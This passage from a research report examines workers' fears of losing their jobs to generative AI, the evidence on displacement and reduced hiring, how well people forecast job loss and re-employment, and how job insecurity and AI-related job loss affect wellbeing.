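| Hartley and colleagues | Chance of losing your job to generative AI within two years | Average of 20% |
| Gallup (Makridis) | How likely new technology, automation or AI is to eliminate your job within five years | 3–4% "very likely" in most waves; about 19% "somewhat" or "very" likely in early 2026 |
| Boston Fed | Agreement with "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" | 5% agreed in late 2024, 10% in late 2025 |
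| SHRM | Chance that your employer will eliminate your job within five years because generative AI has made the role obsolete | 39% said zero; most said 10% or less |

The 20% in the first row is an average probability, while the 19% in the second is a share of people. If every worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job, the first survey would report 20%, but Gallup might find that almost nobody thought job loss was likely.

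SHRM asked about a longer period than Hartley and colleagues did, so its respondents should have given higher answers. If a worker's risk is the same every year, a 20% chance over two years becomes 43% over five. The two surveys conflict less than this comparison suggests, because SHRM reports what most people said, and a minority of very high answers can raise an average without changing what most people said. In both surveys, many people gave a figure close to zero and a few gave one above 50%.

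Workers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. A claims handler might expect her employer to keep her role but need half as many people to fill it. She could then tell Hartley and colleagues that she may well lose her job and tell SHRM that her role won't become obsolete. SHRM's analysis also covers only 46 occupations, which don't represent the whole workforce.

The Boston Fed asked about worry, which depends on how much losing the job would hurt a worker as well as how likely she thinks it is. Someone about to retire might think AI will probably take his job and not mind, while a single parent might worry a lot about a small chance. The increase from 5% to 10% in a year could mean that workers saw more risk, or that the same risk bothered them more.

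In the same survey, 60% of respondents expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry, but only 10% were worried about their own jobs. Both answers can be reasonable. If an industry is about to cut one job in twenty, everyone in it can correctly expect layoffs and still be right that their own job is probably safe. But in trade, manufacturing and transportation the figures were 65% and 3%, and wishful thinking may explain some of that wider gap.

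Of these questions, only those that ask for a numerical chance by a certain date allow researchers to check properly whether workers were right.

### Has the fear come true?

To see whether AI was already replacing workers, Hartley and colleagues compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose AI can do many of a claims handler's tasks but few of a roofer's. If AI is replacing workers, job advertisements for claims handlers should have fallen relative to those for roofers, and claims handlers should have become more likely than before, relative to roofers, to move from work into unemployment. The comparison removes the effect of anything that hits both occupations equally, such as a general slowdown.

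They made this comparison across 85 groups of occupations. When the share of an occupation's workers they predicted would use AI was 10 percentage points higher, job advertisements fell by 2.7% and workers' monthly risk of becoming unemployed rose by 0.14 percentage points. Both effects could be due to chance.

For layoffs, Hartley and colleagues go too far in saying that these results rule out anything close to the displacement people fear. The top of their confidence interval is an increase of about 0.37 percentage points in the monthly layoff rate, a third of the usual 1.1%. Over two years, that would add up to between 8 and 9 percentage points, which is less than half of the 20% that workers expect but still a great deal of job loss.

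One of their checks also gave a different result for job advertisements. When they measured exposure with a score from the AI company Anthropic, advertisements fell by 11% for the same difference in predicted use, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. They distrust this estimate because the score is based largely on actual AI use, and firms that were already cutting costs may have adopted AI faster.

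Nobody can yet say whether the workers were wrong. The forecasts from early 2025 run until early 2027 and those from March 2026 run until March 2028, but the data on advertisements end in February 2025 and the data on job losses end in November 2025. Hartley and colleagues write that the fears "are not borne out", but they accept that workers may be foreseeing job losses that haven't happened yet.

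In the Miami Herald, the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs equates 9% of American workers with 15 million people. By that measure, the workers' average forecast of 20% means AI would displace about 33 million people in two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.4 million people displaced for any reason in the three years from 2023 to 2025, so AI alone would have to displace people nearly seven times as fast as all causes together did then. The official count is probably too low, because it relies on people's memories and leaves out the self-employed, but not by enough to explain the difference. Goldman Sachs earlier forecast that AI would displace 6–7% of workers over about ten years. The workers' average is therefore probably too high, unless displacement speeds up enormously.

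Hartley and colleagues also compare the 20% with job loss from any cause, but their figures don't agree. They first say workers expect a 16–18% chance of losing their jobs in a year, and later give an expected rate of 13% and an actual rate of 16%. They then conclude that the actual rate over two years is slightly below 20%. If every worker faced a separate 16% risk each year, 29% would lose a job within two years. A figure below 20% is possible only if mostly the same people lose jobs in both years.

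These rates are far higher than the official displacement figures, presumably because they also count people who were fired for their conduct or whose temporary jobs ended. Depending on which two-year figure is right, the job loss workers expect from AI alone is either about two-thirds of the current total from all causes or slightly more than that total. This may be partly because people give a higher number when a question names one frightening cause than when it asks about all causes together.

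### People who are never hired

AI can reduce employment without anyone losing a job. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds training, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005–2019 trend had continued. The missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", the researchers write, as quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). AI companies have a stake in this debate, and RAISE US's partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

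The researchers don't attribute the whole gap to AI, since higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it. Their evidence on entry-level jobs points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3–8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. But those industries may also have hired too many people during the pandemic.

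Young graduates were also having more trouble finding work long before ChatGPT. All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, cites Cleveland Fed research showing that their job-finding rate has been falling for decades. McKinsey reports that New York Fed economists attribute much of the recent rise in graduate unemployment to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. AI may well contribute, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

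Surveys that ask workers about losing their jobs can't detect this harm. A 22-year-old who would have become a trainee claims handler has no job to lose, so she doesn't appear in those surveys or in the official count of displaced workers. Comparing layoffs between occupations would miss her too. A fall in job advertisements could reveal the problem, but Hartley and colleagues' data on advertisements end in February 2025, a few months before the year in which the entry-level share was low.

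Weak hiring also matters to people who have jobs, because they would probably be out of work for longer if they lost them. Suppose a claims handler who lost her job would normally have a 25% chance of finding another each month. She would be out of work for four months on average and have a 3% chance of still being jobless after a year. If the monthly chance fell to 15%, the average would rise to nearly seven months and the chance of a jobless year to 14%. Her employer might meanwhile shrink by not replacing people who leave, which could cut her risk of losing her job from 10% to 7%. She would be right to say that her job had become safer, but her chance of losing it and spending at least a year out of work would have tripled, from 0.3% to 1%.

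Workers who keep their jobs may lose pay instead. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that use AI most, but no detectable effect on employment. It also measured exposure by how much people use Anthropic's AI, so the decline could reflect struggling employers adopting AI faster.

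### How well do people foresee losing a job?

Workers' expectations do help predict job loss in general. Kassenboehmer and Schatz review several studies that compared expectations with outcomes, including one by Melvin Stephens from 2004. All of them found that people who expected to lose their jobs were more likely to lose them soon, even after the researchers accounted for differences in jobs and personal characteristics. Hartley and colleagues also cite research by Stephens and by Nathaniel Hendren as evidence that workers change their spending when they think a layoff is likely, before any job loss.

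Workers' expectations can also be fairly accurate on average. Hartley and colleagues report an expected rate of 13% and an actual rate of 16%, which suggests that workers were slightly too hopeful, although the two figures come from different surveys.

This record may not carry over to AI. An employee can usually see some signs of an ordinary layoff, such as falling orders or a contract that is about to end. Whether AI replaces her depends on what future systems can do and whether her employer buys them, and she may know little about either. Even without AI, two to three years before they became unemployed, the Germans in the previous section showed no sign of expecting a worse life. A worker's forecast for the next few months is probably much more reliable than her forecast for the next five years.

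Workers may still be right about which jobs are most at risk. SHRM found that the occupations whose workers expected the most displacement also tended to score high on its measure of automation risk. However, that measure comes from the same survey, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two were independent.

### How well do people foresee finding another?

The claims handler would have to judge her chances of finding new work while she still had her old job. Kassenboehmer and Schatz describe a 2012 study by Dickerson and Green that tested such forecasts in Germany and Australia. Surveys had asked employed people about their prospects of finding another job if they lost theirs. Among those who then lost their jobs, the answers were related to whether they found work. In the Australian data, numerical answers predicted this better than answers in words.

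People can be right about who will find work sooner but wrong about how soon. Research by Johannes Spinnewijn, and later by Spinnewijn with Andreas Mueller and Giorgio Topa, found that American job seekers were, on average, too optimistic about how soon they would find work. The bias was especially strong among the long-term unemployed, because people didn't lower their expectations as their search went on.

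Kassenboehmer and Schatz's German results are more mixed. Unemployed people who put their chance of finding work within two years at 70–80% were 23 percentage points more likely to find it than people who put it at zero. But a statistical model that used facts such as age, work history and personality predicted much better, scoring 0.58 to the people's 0.30 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The number of years someone had spent unemployed over their career was, by itself, a better predictor than their own forecast.

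The errors went in both directions. People with three to five years of past unemployment were too pessimistic, while those with more than five years tended to be too optimistic, even though they gave the lowest forecasts. Former managers, professionals, technicians and clerks were 4–8 percentage points more likely to underestimate their chances than people from unskilled jobs.

The American and German findings may differ partly because the forecasts covered different lengths of time. A man who expects to find work within three months and takes ten was too optimistic. If he also put his chance of finding work within two years at only 50%, he might have been too pessimistic about the longer period. The claims handler could likewise underestimate how long her savings have to last and still be too pessimistic about ever working again.

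Kassenboehmer and Schatz's data on German office workers come from 1999 to 2009, when someone who lost one office job could usually look for another like it. If AI is reducing demand for the whole occupation, a forecast that would have been too pessimistic then might be accurate now. The German workers' pessimism is therefore not a good reason to reassure a pessimistic office worker today.

### What would the next job pay?

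Displaced workers who find new jobs often earn less than before. The number of Americans displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years rose by 746,000 between the last two official surveys, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). Among those who moved from one full-time job to another and reported their earnings, only about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. If that share applied to all of the nearly two-thirds who were back in work, only about a third of these displaced workers would have had a job that paid at least as much as their old one.

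These figures cover every cause of displacement. Economists at Goldman Sachs studied displacement by technology in particular. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reports that they identified occupations that new technology had disrupted since 1980 and used long-running surveys to follow workers who lost jobs in them. According to Fortune (2026), these workers took about a month longer to find a new job than people displaced from more stable occupations, and their loss of real earnings was over 3% larger. They often moved into more routine work, because the technology that eliminated their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable.

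Over ten years, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of people displaced for other reasons, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Math Behind 16,000 Monthly Job Losses*. Workers displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

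A claims handler could therefore correctly predict that she would be back at work within six months and still be too hopeful about her life in year five, if she assumed the new job would be as good as the old one. Her prospects could also be worse than those of the workers Goldman Sachs studied, because AI may be able to do much of the routine office work she would otherwise fall back on.

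## What does the fear of losing a job cost people who keep it?

A claims handler who expects AI to take her job may turn out to be wrong, but she will still have spent months or years worrying about it. Studies that follow only people who lose their jobs don't measure this harm.

### How unhappy are worried workers?

In *Scarring or Scaring?*, Knabe and Rätzel (2008) used German panel data from 1984 to 2005 to compare worried employees with unemployed people. Interviewers asked employees how concerned they were about their job security and unemployed people how hard it would be to find a suitable job.

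The table shows how much lower life satisfaction was than in a secure full-time job. The estimates are based on changes in each person's answers over time, holding household income constant. Only their relative sizes are meaningful, because they are not measured in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

| Situation | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, somewhat concerned about job security | −0.42 | −0.31 |
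| Employed, very concerned | −0.93 | −0.62 |
| Unemployed, new job easy to find | −0.51 | −0.05 |
| Unemployed, new job difficult to find | −1.67 | −1.09 |
| Unemployed, new job almost impossible to find | −2.07 | −1.23 |

About two-thirds of unemployed people said a new job would be difficult to find. Employees who were very concerned about their job security had lost more than half as much life satisfaction as this group, and those who were somewhat concerned had lost at least a quarter as much.

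Employees who were very concerned about losing their jobs were less satisfied than unemployed people who thought they could easily find work. Knabe and Rätzel conclude that when a person's prospects are good, being unemployed matters much less than earlier studies suggested. But only about 5% of the unemployed said a new job would be easy to find.

### Scars and fears

Knabe and Rätzel also argue that past unemployment lowers people's satisfaction mainly by making them afraid of losing another job. Among employees who had been unemployed for more than two-thirds of the previous three years, 33% were very concerned about their job security, compared with 14% of those with little or no recent unemployment.

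If fear explains the scar, the scar should shrink once the analysis accounts for fear. When Knabe and Rätzel compared different people, it shrank by only 31% among both employed men and employed women. When they compared people with their earlier selves, they found no reliable scar among employed men even before accounting for fear, and employed women were more satisfied if they had more past unemployment. Their conclusion that unemployment "scars" because it "scares" is therefore too strong for people who are back in work. The evidence is better for men who were unemployed when interviewed, because the effect of their past unemployment shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

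*Scarred from the past or afraid of the future?* reports a similar result for job satisfaction across Europe. Past unemployment no longer made a significant difference once the analysis included employees' perceived risk of future unemployment. But the study used a single survey, so it could not track changes in the same people over time.

Fear could still explain why the lasting harm in Eberl and colleagues' study fell mostly on people who had been unemployed repeatedly, since they have the most reason to expect to lose a job again.

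### Does the fear cause the unhappiness?

People who worry about their jobs may be unhappy for other reasons. In a survey of 2,017 American workers for the American Psychological Association, 53% of workers with a disability worried that AI might make some or all of their duties obsolete, compared with 37% of other workers (Chan and Stolle, 2025, *Worker attitudes toward AI, technology, job security, and retraining*). Worried workers in that survey would probably be in worse health on average even if worrying had no effect on health.

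Knabe and Rätzel compared people with their earlier selves, which removes lasting differences like these but not the effect of a change in mood. They acknowledge that a man who becomes depressed may rate his life lower and also start to think his job is at risk.

Studies that measure fear first and symptoms later get mixed results. In *Prepartum working conditions predict mental health symptoms 14 months postpartum*, a German study of new parents, job insecurity during pregnancy predicted symptoms of depression 14 months after birth. It no longer predicted those later symptoms once the researchers accounted for the symptoms parents already had during pregnancy.

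*Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms* followed 965 young Swedish women and found that those whose job insecurity was one standard deviation higher had depressive symptoms about a tenth of a standard deviation higher two years later, after accounting for earlier symptoms. The estimate from symptoms to later insecurity was 0.06 and not statistically significant, but the two estimates are close enough that both effects may be real.

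The effect can look larger over longer periods. In *Precarious Work as Risk Factor for 5-Year Increase in Depressive Symptoms*, the odds of worsening symptoms over five years were 2.5 times as high for men with insecure jobs as for other men. If 10% of men with secure jobs got worse, about 22% of men with insecure jobs would have. For women the odds were 1.4 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also cite a meta-analysis of 13 studies that followed people over time, which found a higher average risk of depressive symptoms among workers with insecure jobs.

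*Does job insecurity deteriorate health?* (Caroli and Godard, 2016) looks only at fear that comes from a worker's surroundings rather than his temperament, using data on men in 22 European countries. Strong employment protection laws make workers feel safer, especially in industries that would otherwise dismiss many people, so Caroli and Godard predicted each man's insecurity from his country's laws and his industry. In a simple comparison, insecure men had worse health on almost every measure. When Caroli and Godard used only the predicted part of the insecurity, they found effects only on headaches or eyestrain and on skin problems. Estimates of this kind are usually imprecise, so other effects may exist but be too small to detect.

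*Whistle While You Work* used a similar method for older American workers and got the opposite result. It predicted workers' fear of losing their jobs from downsizing and from changes in employment in their state and industry, and found that this fear had much larger effects on stress, depression and general health than a simple comparison showed. But employees who survive a round of layoffs often have to do their former colleagues' work too, which could raise their stress even if they felt safe.

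Fear of losing a job probably does harm mental health, but Knabe and Rätzel's estimates may well overstate its effect.

### Waiting for a layoff

Wellbeing may also fall before a job loss that does happen. Averaged over men and women, wellbeing dropped by nearly 0.8 points on becoming unemployed in the yearly German panel, about 0.3 more than in Lawes and colleagues' study of people who had already been warned. The people in that study could have lost the other 0.3 points while they waited. That would be plausible if worried employees lose between a quarter and a half as much wellbeing as unemployed people do. But Lawes and colleagues' confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.8, so the two drops may be the same size.

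Wellbeing could also fall earlier for reasons other than fear. A company about to close may already have cut overtime and stopped replacing people who leave, and work there may have become unpleasant.

### Robots and AI

Studies of automation usually measure how exposed workers are to a technology, not how much they fear it. *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2020) compared American counties from 2005 to 2011. Where exposure to industrial robots was one standard deviation higher, people reported 17% more days of poor mental health, and deaths from drugs or alcohol were 7% higher. Suicides didn't increase significantly. These figures cover everyone in the county, including people who had lost their jobs, so they don't show how fear affected people who kept theirs.

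Gihleb and colleagues followed individual workers in Germany and found no significant effect of robots on mental health or life satisfaction. They point out that new service jobs there made up for the factory jobs that robots replaced. But *Are they coming for us?* (2024), which also used the German panel, found that workers' mental health worsened as their industry used more robots, mainly because they worried about their jobs and felt they achieved less at work. The effect was especially severe for people close to retirement and those in low-skilled or routine jobs.

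The two studies isolated the effect of robots in different ways. Gihleb and colleagues predicted each worker's exposure from the type of school they had attended, to avoid mistaking the effects of later career choices for effects of robots. The other study used robot numbers in 14 manufacturing sectors from 2002 to 2018. Whether the estimated effect is positive or negative seems to depend on the method, so the average effect in Germany was probably not large.

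For AI, the main study that follows people over time is *Artificial Intelligence and the Wellbeing of Workers* by Giuntella, König and Stella (2025), which uses two decades of data from the same panel. It found no clear evidence that exposure to AI harmed mental health or job satisfaction, according to Workplace Insight's *Workplace AI doesn’t appear to be having a negative effect on wellbeing*. Physical health may have improved slightly, particularly among workers without a degree. But most of those two decades came before the release of ChatGPT, so the study provides little evidence of how workers feel now that AI can do much more of their work.

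Fear can do harm even when the average effect is near zero, because a new technology can frighten some workers while making the job easier for others. In Gihleb and colleagues' German data, for example, exposure to robots made physically demanding work 4% less common and disability 5% less common.

*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) measured AI use and fear of being replaced separately in a 2023 survey of 5,742 Finnish employees. People who used AI at work were no more or less satisfied with their jobs than similar people who didn't. But employees who thought technology might soon replace their work were less satisfied than others, whether or not their workplace used AI. This is a single survey, so the dissatisfaction may have come first and made people more inclined to see a threat.

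Other surveys have linked AI to both lower and higher wellbeing. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security among people more exposed to AI and automated management. Exposure explained almost none of the variation in how threatened they felt, so fear is unlikely to explain the difference. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Mental Health of Manufacturing Workers* found that Chinese factory workers surveyed in 2018 had better mental health where there was more AI, partly because their working conditions were better.

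### One hundred worried workers

Fear affects many more people than displacement does, so it could do more harm in total even if it harms each person much less. Suppose 100 workers spend two years somewhat concerned about losing their jobs to AI. Five of them then lose their jobs, spend two years unemployed and recover fully when they find work.

Unemployment lowers life satisfaction by about one point among men in the German data, and Knabe and Rätzel's estimates imply that being somewhat concerned about losing a job lowers it by about a quarter as much. These losses can be added up in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

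Loss from fear: 100 × 0.25 × 2 = 50 WELLBYs

Loss from displacement: 5 × 1 × 2 = 10 WELLBYs

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Loss from fear | Loss from displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 10 |
| Workers are very concerned | 112 | 10 |
| The five stay unemployed for five years | 50 | 25 |
| 20 workers lose their jobs | 50 | 40 |
| Fear causes only a tenth of the estimated loss | 5 | 10 |

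Fear does more harm than displacement in every row except the last. Even if 20 workers lose their jobs, the share American workers expect on average, fear does slightly more harm. The result depends mainly on how much of the link between fear and dissatisfaction is causal. In the starting case, displacement does more harm if fear causes less than a fifth of the estimated loss, and the studies above don't rule that out.

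The calculation also assumes that all 100 workers would have felt secure without AI. About 40% of the employees in Knabe and Rätzel's data were somewhat concerned about their jobs long before generative AI. If 40 of the 100 would have been just as concerned without AI, the loss from fear of AI falls from 50 to 30.

The two losses are also distributed very differently. In the starting case, every worker loses half a WELLBY to fear, while the five who lose their jobs each lose another two. The total leaves out the higher risk of death after displacement.

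### Does fear help?

Fear might be worth the harm it does if it led people to save, retrain or look for safer work. Bryson and colleagues tested part of this by following employees from a 2018 survey through official Finnish records until 2023. Those who had feared that technology would replace them were no more likely than similar employees to change occupation or become full-time students. They were also no more likely to become unemployed, except in 2020, during the pandemic.

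This is only weak evidence that fear doesn't prompt action. Roughly 300 of the employees surveyed, about 8%, reported the fear, so the study could have missed modest effects. The records also wouldn't show whether someone had taken an evening course, saved more, or moved to a safer employer in the same occupation. Employees in Finland, which has a strong safety net, may see less need to prepare than Americans do. Workers may also leave the preparation to their employer. In Chan and Stolle's survey, about 60% of American workers were confident that their employer would retrain them if AI replaced their duties.

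There is better evidence about spending, which research cited by Hartley and colleagues links to expected layoffs. Building up savings could make later unemployment less harmful.

But preparing can't prevent more harm than losing the job is expected to cause. In the starting case, each worker has a 5% chance of losing two WELLBYs, an expected loss of 0.1. Two years of fear lower her wellbeing by 0.5 WELLBYs, five times as much as even perfect preparation could prevent. If fear causes only a tenth of that estimated loss, or 0.05 WELLBYs, it would do no net harm if it led her to prevent at least half of the expected loss from losing her job.

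Workers can also prepare without being afraid. A claims handler who calmly puts her risk of losing her job at 5% can set aside three months' pay as easily as one who lies awake over it. Fear can even make preparing harder, as the weaker job search of Kassenboehmer and Schatz's pessimists suggests.

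## Would losing a job to AI feel different from losing one for another reason?

Almost everything known about wellbeing after job loss comes from studies of people who lost their jobs to closures, cutbacks or dismissals, mostly before AI could do much office work. The claims handler's loss might differ because no person replaces her, her skills may lose their value for good, and many others may lose their jobs at the same time.

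### Replaced by a robot or by a person

In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni tested whether people mind more when a machine or another person takes a job. They ran 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

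*Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (Boston University, 2019) describes a study in which participants read about a firm that had to cut costs and could replace its staff with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned them to judge the choice as outsiders or to imagine that they were about to lose their own jobs. *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of the outsiders preferred human replacements, compared with 40% of those imagining their own job loss. In a later study, participants rated how sad, angry or frustrated they would feel. They expected to feel worse about robots than about human replacements when other people's jobs were at stake, but the reverse was true when the jobs were their own.

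Granulo and colleagues suggest that losing a job to a machine threatens people's self-worth less because they compare themselves less with machines than with other people. The threat was also smaller when participants imagined being replaced by a person who relied on AI. But participants saw robots as a greater danger to their economic future than human replacements. If this is right, the claims handler would feel less humiliated than if a colleague had taken her job, but more worried about finding similar work.

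Most of these are reactions to imagined job loss. The Technical University of Munich reports the same effects among people who had recently become unemployed, so they aren't limited to people who have never been unemployed. Still, a preference for one kind of replacement doesn't show how much either would hurt or for how long.

Judging whether the older evidence applies to AI also requires comparing replacement by a machine with plant closures, where nobody takes over the work. The experiments compare it with replacement by another person, but someone whose employer hires another person for the same work hasn't been displaced. Suppose the threat to self-worth is 6 out of 10 when another person takes the job, 4 when a machine does and 2 when the whole factory shuts. The experiments would correctly show that machines are less threatening than people, but studies of plant closures would still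 understate the harm from AI.

### What workers displaced by AI describe

No known study compares workers displaced by AI with similar workers displaced for other reasons. The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 24 people aged 25 to 45 in four Indian cities, reported in *Psychological impacts of AI-induced job displacement among Indian IT professionals* (Sharma, Deb and colleagues, 2025). Some had lost their jobs because of AI, while others were still employed but had no projects or had moved to less skilled work.

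Many of them felt that the machine had seriously threatened their self-worth. A systems analyst with ten years' experience asked, "Now they say a bot does it faster. What am I then?" Others avoided work chat groups or LinkedIn because they couldn't bear to see how colleagues were getting on. This may explain how the interviews fit with the experiments, since people who don't compare themselves with a machine can still compare themselves with the colleagues it didn't replace.

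The interviews can't show that AI made the experience worse, because people who lose their jobs for other reasons also describe shame and a lost identity. Sharma and colleagues recruited people with relevant experiences, partly through other participants, which may have favoured those with painful stories. Some remarks also appear in the paper more than once with different wording, so the quotations may not be exact.

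Many of the Indian workers hadn't expected to lose their roles. One developer had won an award for excellence a month earlier. *Creative destruction* (2026) found similar overconfidence in an experimental market for games. The human makers expected to outsell the AI and changed their minds only after seeing it at work. Games made entirely by AI did better than those made by amateurs and professionals, even when people knew how little humans had been involved.

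*Creative destruction* argues that this kind of surprise makes displacement more harmful, because workers who don't expect it have little reason to retrain or change occupation beforehand. That is plausible, but a game-making experiment is limited evidence about careers. American workers as a whole probably overestimate their risk from AI. Those who are surprised may be the ones who know that AI threatens jobs but think their own work is too good for a machine to match.

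### When the occupation disappears

A worker who loses her job in a recession can usually hope that similar jobs will return. Chan and colleagues point out that AI may permanently eliminate some kinds of work, which would make long unemployment more likely for people with specialised skills. That could make losing a job much worse for wellbeing. In Knabe and Rätzel's German data, unemployed men who thought a new job was almost impossible to find had lost four times as much life satisfaction as those who thought it would be easy.

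Permanence might also help some people adapt. Hope of returning to the old life can make it harder to accept a new one, as with the patients who were less satisfied when their bowel surgery was reversible. If there is another occupation she can move into, a claims handler who knows hers is finished may start training for it sooner than one who keeps waiting for insurers to hire again.

Australia's last car plants closed in 2017, after Ford, General Motors and Toyota announced in 2013 and 2014 that they would stop making cars there. About 14,000 people at the carmakers and their suppliers lost their jobs. *Impacts on Workers from the Shutdown of a National Automotive Manufacturing Industry*, by Abayasekara, Johnston and de New, uses tax, welfare and health records to follow more than 4,000 manual workers from the car industry and compare them with similar workers in construction and other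 kinds of manufacturing.

In the year after the closures, the car workers were 6 percentage points less likely to have a job and 15 points more likely to have changed occupation. Their income from work was 29% lower. These effects largely lasted for the next five years. Older, less skilled workers fared worst, with a 44% drop in income.

Yet Abayasekara and colleagues found no increase in the use of psychological therapy or mental health medication. They suggest that counselling and other support may have protected the workers, or that people attach less stigma to job loss when an entire industry shuts. The study can't separate these explanations because the workers had access to support and lost their jobs together.

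The records could also have missed the harm, because a man can become much less satisfied with his life without seeing a therapist. Employment fell by only 6 percentage points, so few of the workers were jobless because of the closures. If each of those few lost one point of life satisfaction and nobody else lost any, the average would fall by 0.06 points. The study is therefore better evidence that people can cope with losing their occupation and some of their pay than that they can cope with having no work.

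The car workers also had advantages that the claims handler may lack. They had more than three years' notice and large redundancy payments. Other industries still needed manual workers, whereas AI may also take over the office jobs most like the claims handler's.

### When many people lose their jobs at once

If unemployment hurts partly because it breaks a social norm, it should hurt less where many people are unemployed. Andrew Clark tested this idea with seven waves of a British panel study in *Unemployment As A Social Norm* (2003). Unemployed people had better psychological wellbeing when more people in their region were unemployed, or when their partner or others in their household were. The effect was much stronger for men. When Clark compared people with their earlier selves, the regional effect held only for men, according to Hajdu and Hajdu (2020), in *Does the unemployment rate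 moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?*

Howley and Knight (2016), in *The externality cost of neighbour's at work*, found a similar pattern in English neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people. The gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people was smaller in neighbourhoods where more people were involuntarily out of work. Unemployment also reduced wellbeing less among people who thought they were similar to their neighbours.

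But Howley and Knight also found that wellbeing in general was lower in neighbourhoods with more joblessness. The gap may therefore be smaller there partly because people with jobs are less happy, and unemployed people may not feel any better.

Hajdu and Hajdu reached the opposite conclusion using surveys of 130,264 people in 137 European regions between 2002 and 2017. To avoid mistaking a region's lasting features, such as policies that make unemployment easier to bear, for an effect of its unemployment rate, they allowed the effect of being unemployed to differ between regions and tested whether it grew or shrank as each region's unemployment rate changed.

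When regional unemployment was 10 percentage points higher, employed people were 0.30 points less satisfied with their lives and unemployed people were 0.56 points less satisfied, so the gap between them was 0.26 points wider. Unemployed people showed no clear extra drop in happiness.

These surveys questioned different people each time, so the mix of unemployed people may have changed. But employers also lay off healthier and better-qualified workers in bad times, which should make the unemployed look better off as a group. Hajdu and Hajdu attribute the extra loss to poor job prospects because it was concentrated among people looking for work. That explanation is plausible, but the difference between job seekers and unemployed people who weren't looking could easily be due to chance.

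Who suffers most may also depend on job prospects. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel found in the German panel that high regional unemployment was especially bad for people with good job prospects, whether or not they had a job. Insecure employees and unemployed people with poor prospects suffered less, and some may even have felt better. A claims handler who would expect to find another job quickly therefore has more to lose from a collapse in hiring than someone who already expected to stay jobless.

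The Danish study of deaths after plant closures also suggests that high unemployment makes job loss worse. Browning and Heinesen split the men by whether local unemployment was above or below 9%. The table shows deaths per 1,000 men in the year of the closure.

| Local unemployment | Displaced men | Comparison group | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 9% | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Below 9% | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

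Over four years, a closure raised the risk of death by 58% where unemployment was high and by 19% where it was low. Over 20 years, the increases were nearly the same, at 12% and 10%. Heart attacks, strokes and other circulatory diseases explain most of the early difference. Browning and Heinesen suggest that men in high-unemployment areas were under more economic stress because they were more likely to stay jobless or accept lower pay.

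Both effects could be real, since having unemployed neighbours may reduce a man's shame without helping him pay his mortgage or find another job. Widespread displacement would probably make the average displaced worker's life worse over the first few years. The evidence that it lowers life satisfaction and raises mortality comes from large samples, while the evidence for a protective norm is mixed.

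AI could also displace many people without making joblessness normal in any one place. Claims handlers across the country might lose their jobs while most of their neighbours kept theirs. If an insurer halved its claims department, those laid off could compare themselves with those who stayed, as the Indian workers did. Lawes and colleagues found no sign that losing a job hurts less when coworkers lose theirs too.

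### Other people who don't need to work

Chan and colleagues compare unemployed people with four other groups and conclude that wellbeing depends less on whether people work than on whether they chose their situation and what society expects of them.

| Group | Do they have paid work? | How people come to be in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | No | They have no job and are looking for one |
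| Retirees | Mostly not | Most choose to retire, but 20–30% feel forced |
| Lottery winners | 85–89% keep working | By luck, among people who buy tickets |
| Gulf state citizens | Many have well-paid public sector jobs | By citizenship |
| Financially dependent spouses | Often not | Partly by choice, partly because of family needs |

Retirees' experience suggests that people can be happy without a job, but it may be a poor guide to how losing one to AI would feel. Over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70% changed little, 25% got worse and then recovered, and 5% improved steadily. However, people who choose when to retire tend to pick a time when they want to stop and can afford to. The study also included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

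Retirees who feel they had to stop working are in worse mental and physical health than those who chose to, even when researchers account for income and earlier events. Part of this difference may have other causes. Illness forces many people to retire, and its effects are hard to account for completely. People who are unhappy in retirement may also be more likely to remember it as forced.

A study of mothers separates the effect of choice from the effect of work a little better. Mothers who were at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than mothers who had to work for the money and would have preferred to be at home. This supports the idea that preferences matter. But neither group had what it wanted, and the mothers without jobs did worse, which suggests that work itself matters too. Some mothers may also have wanted a job because they were unhappy at home.

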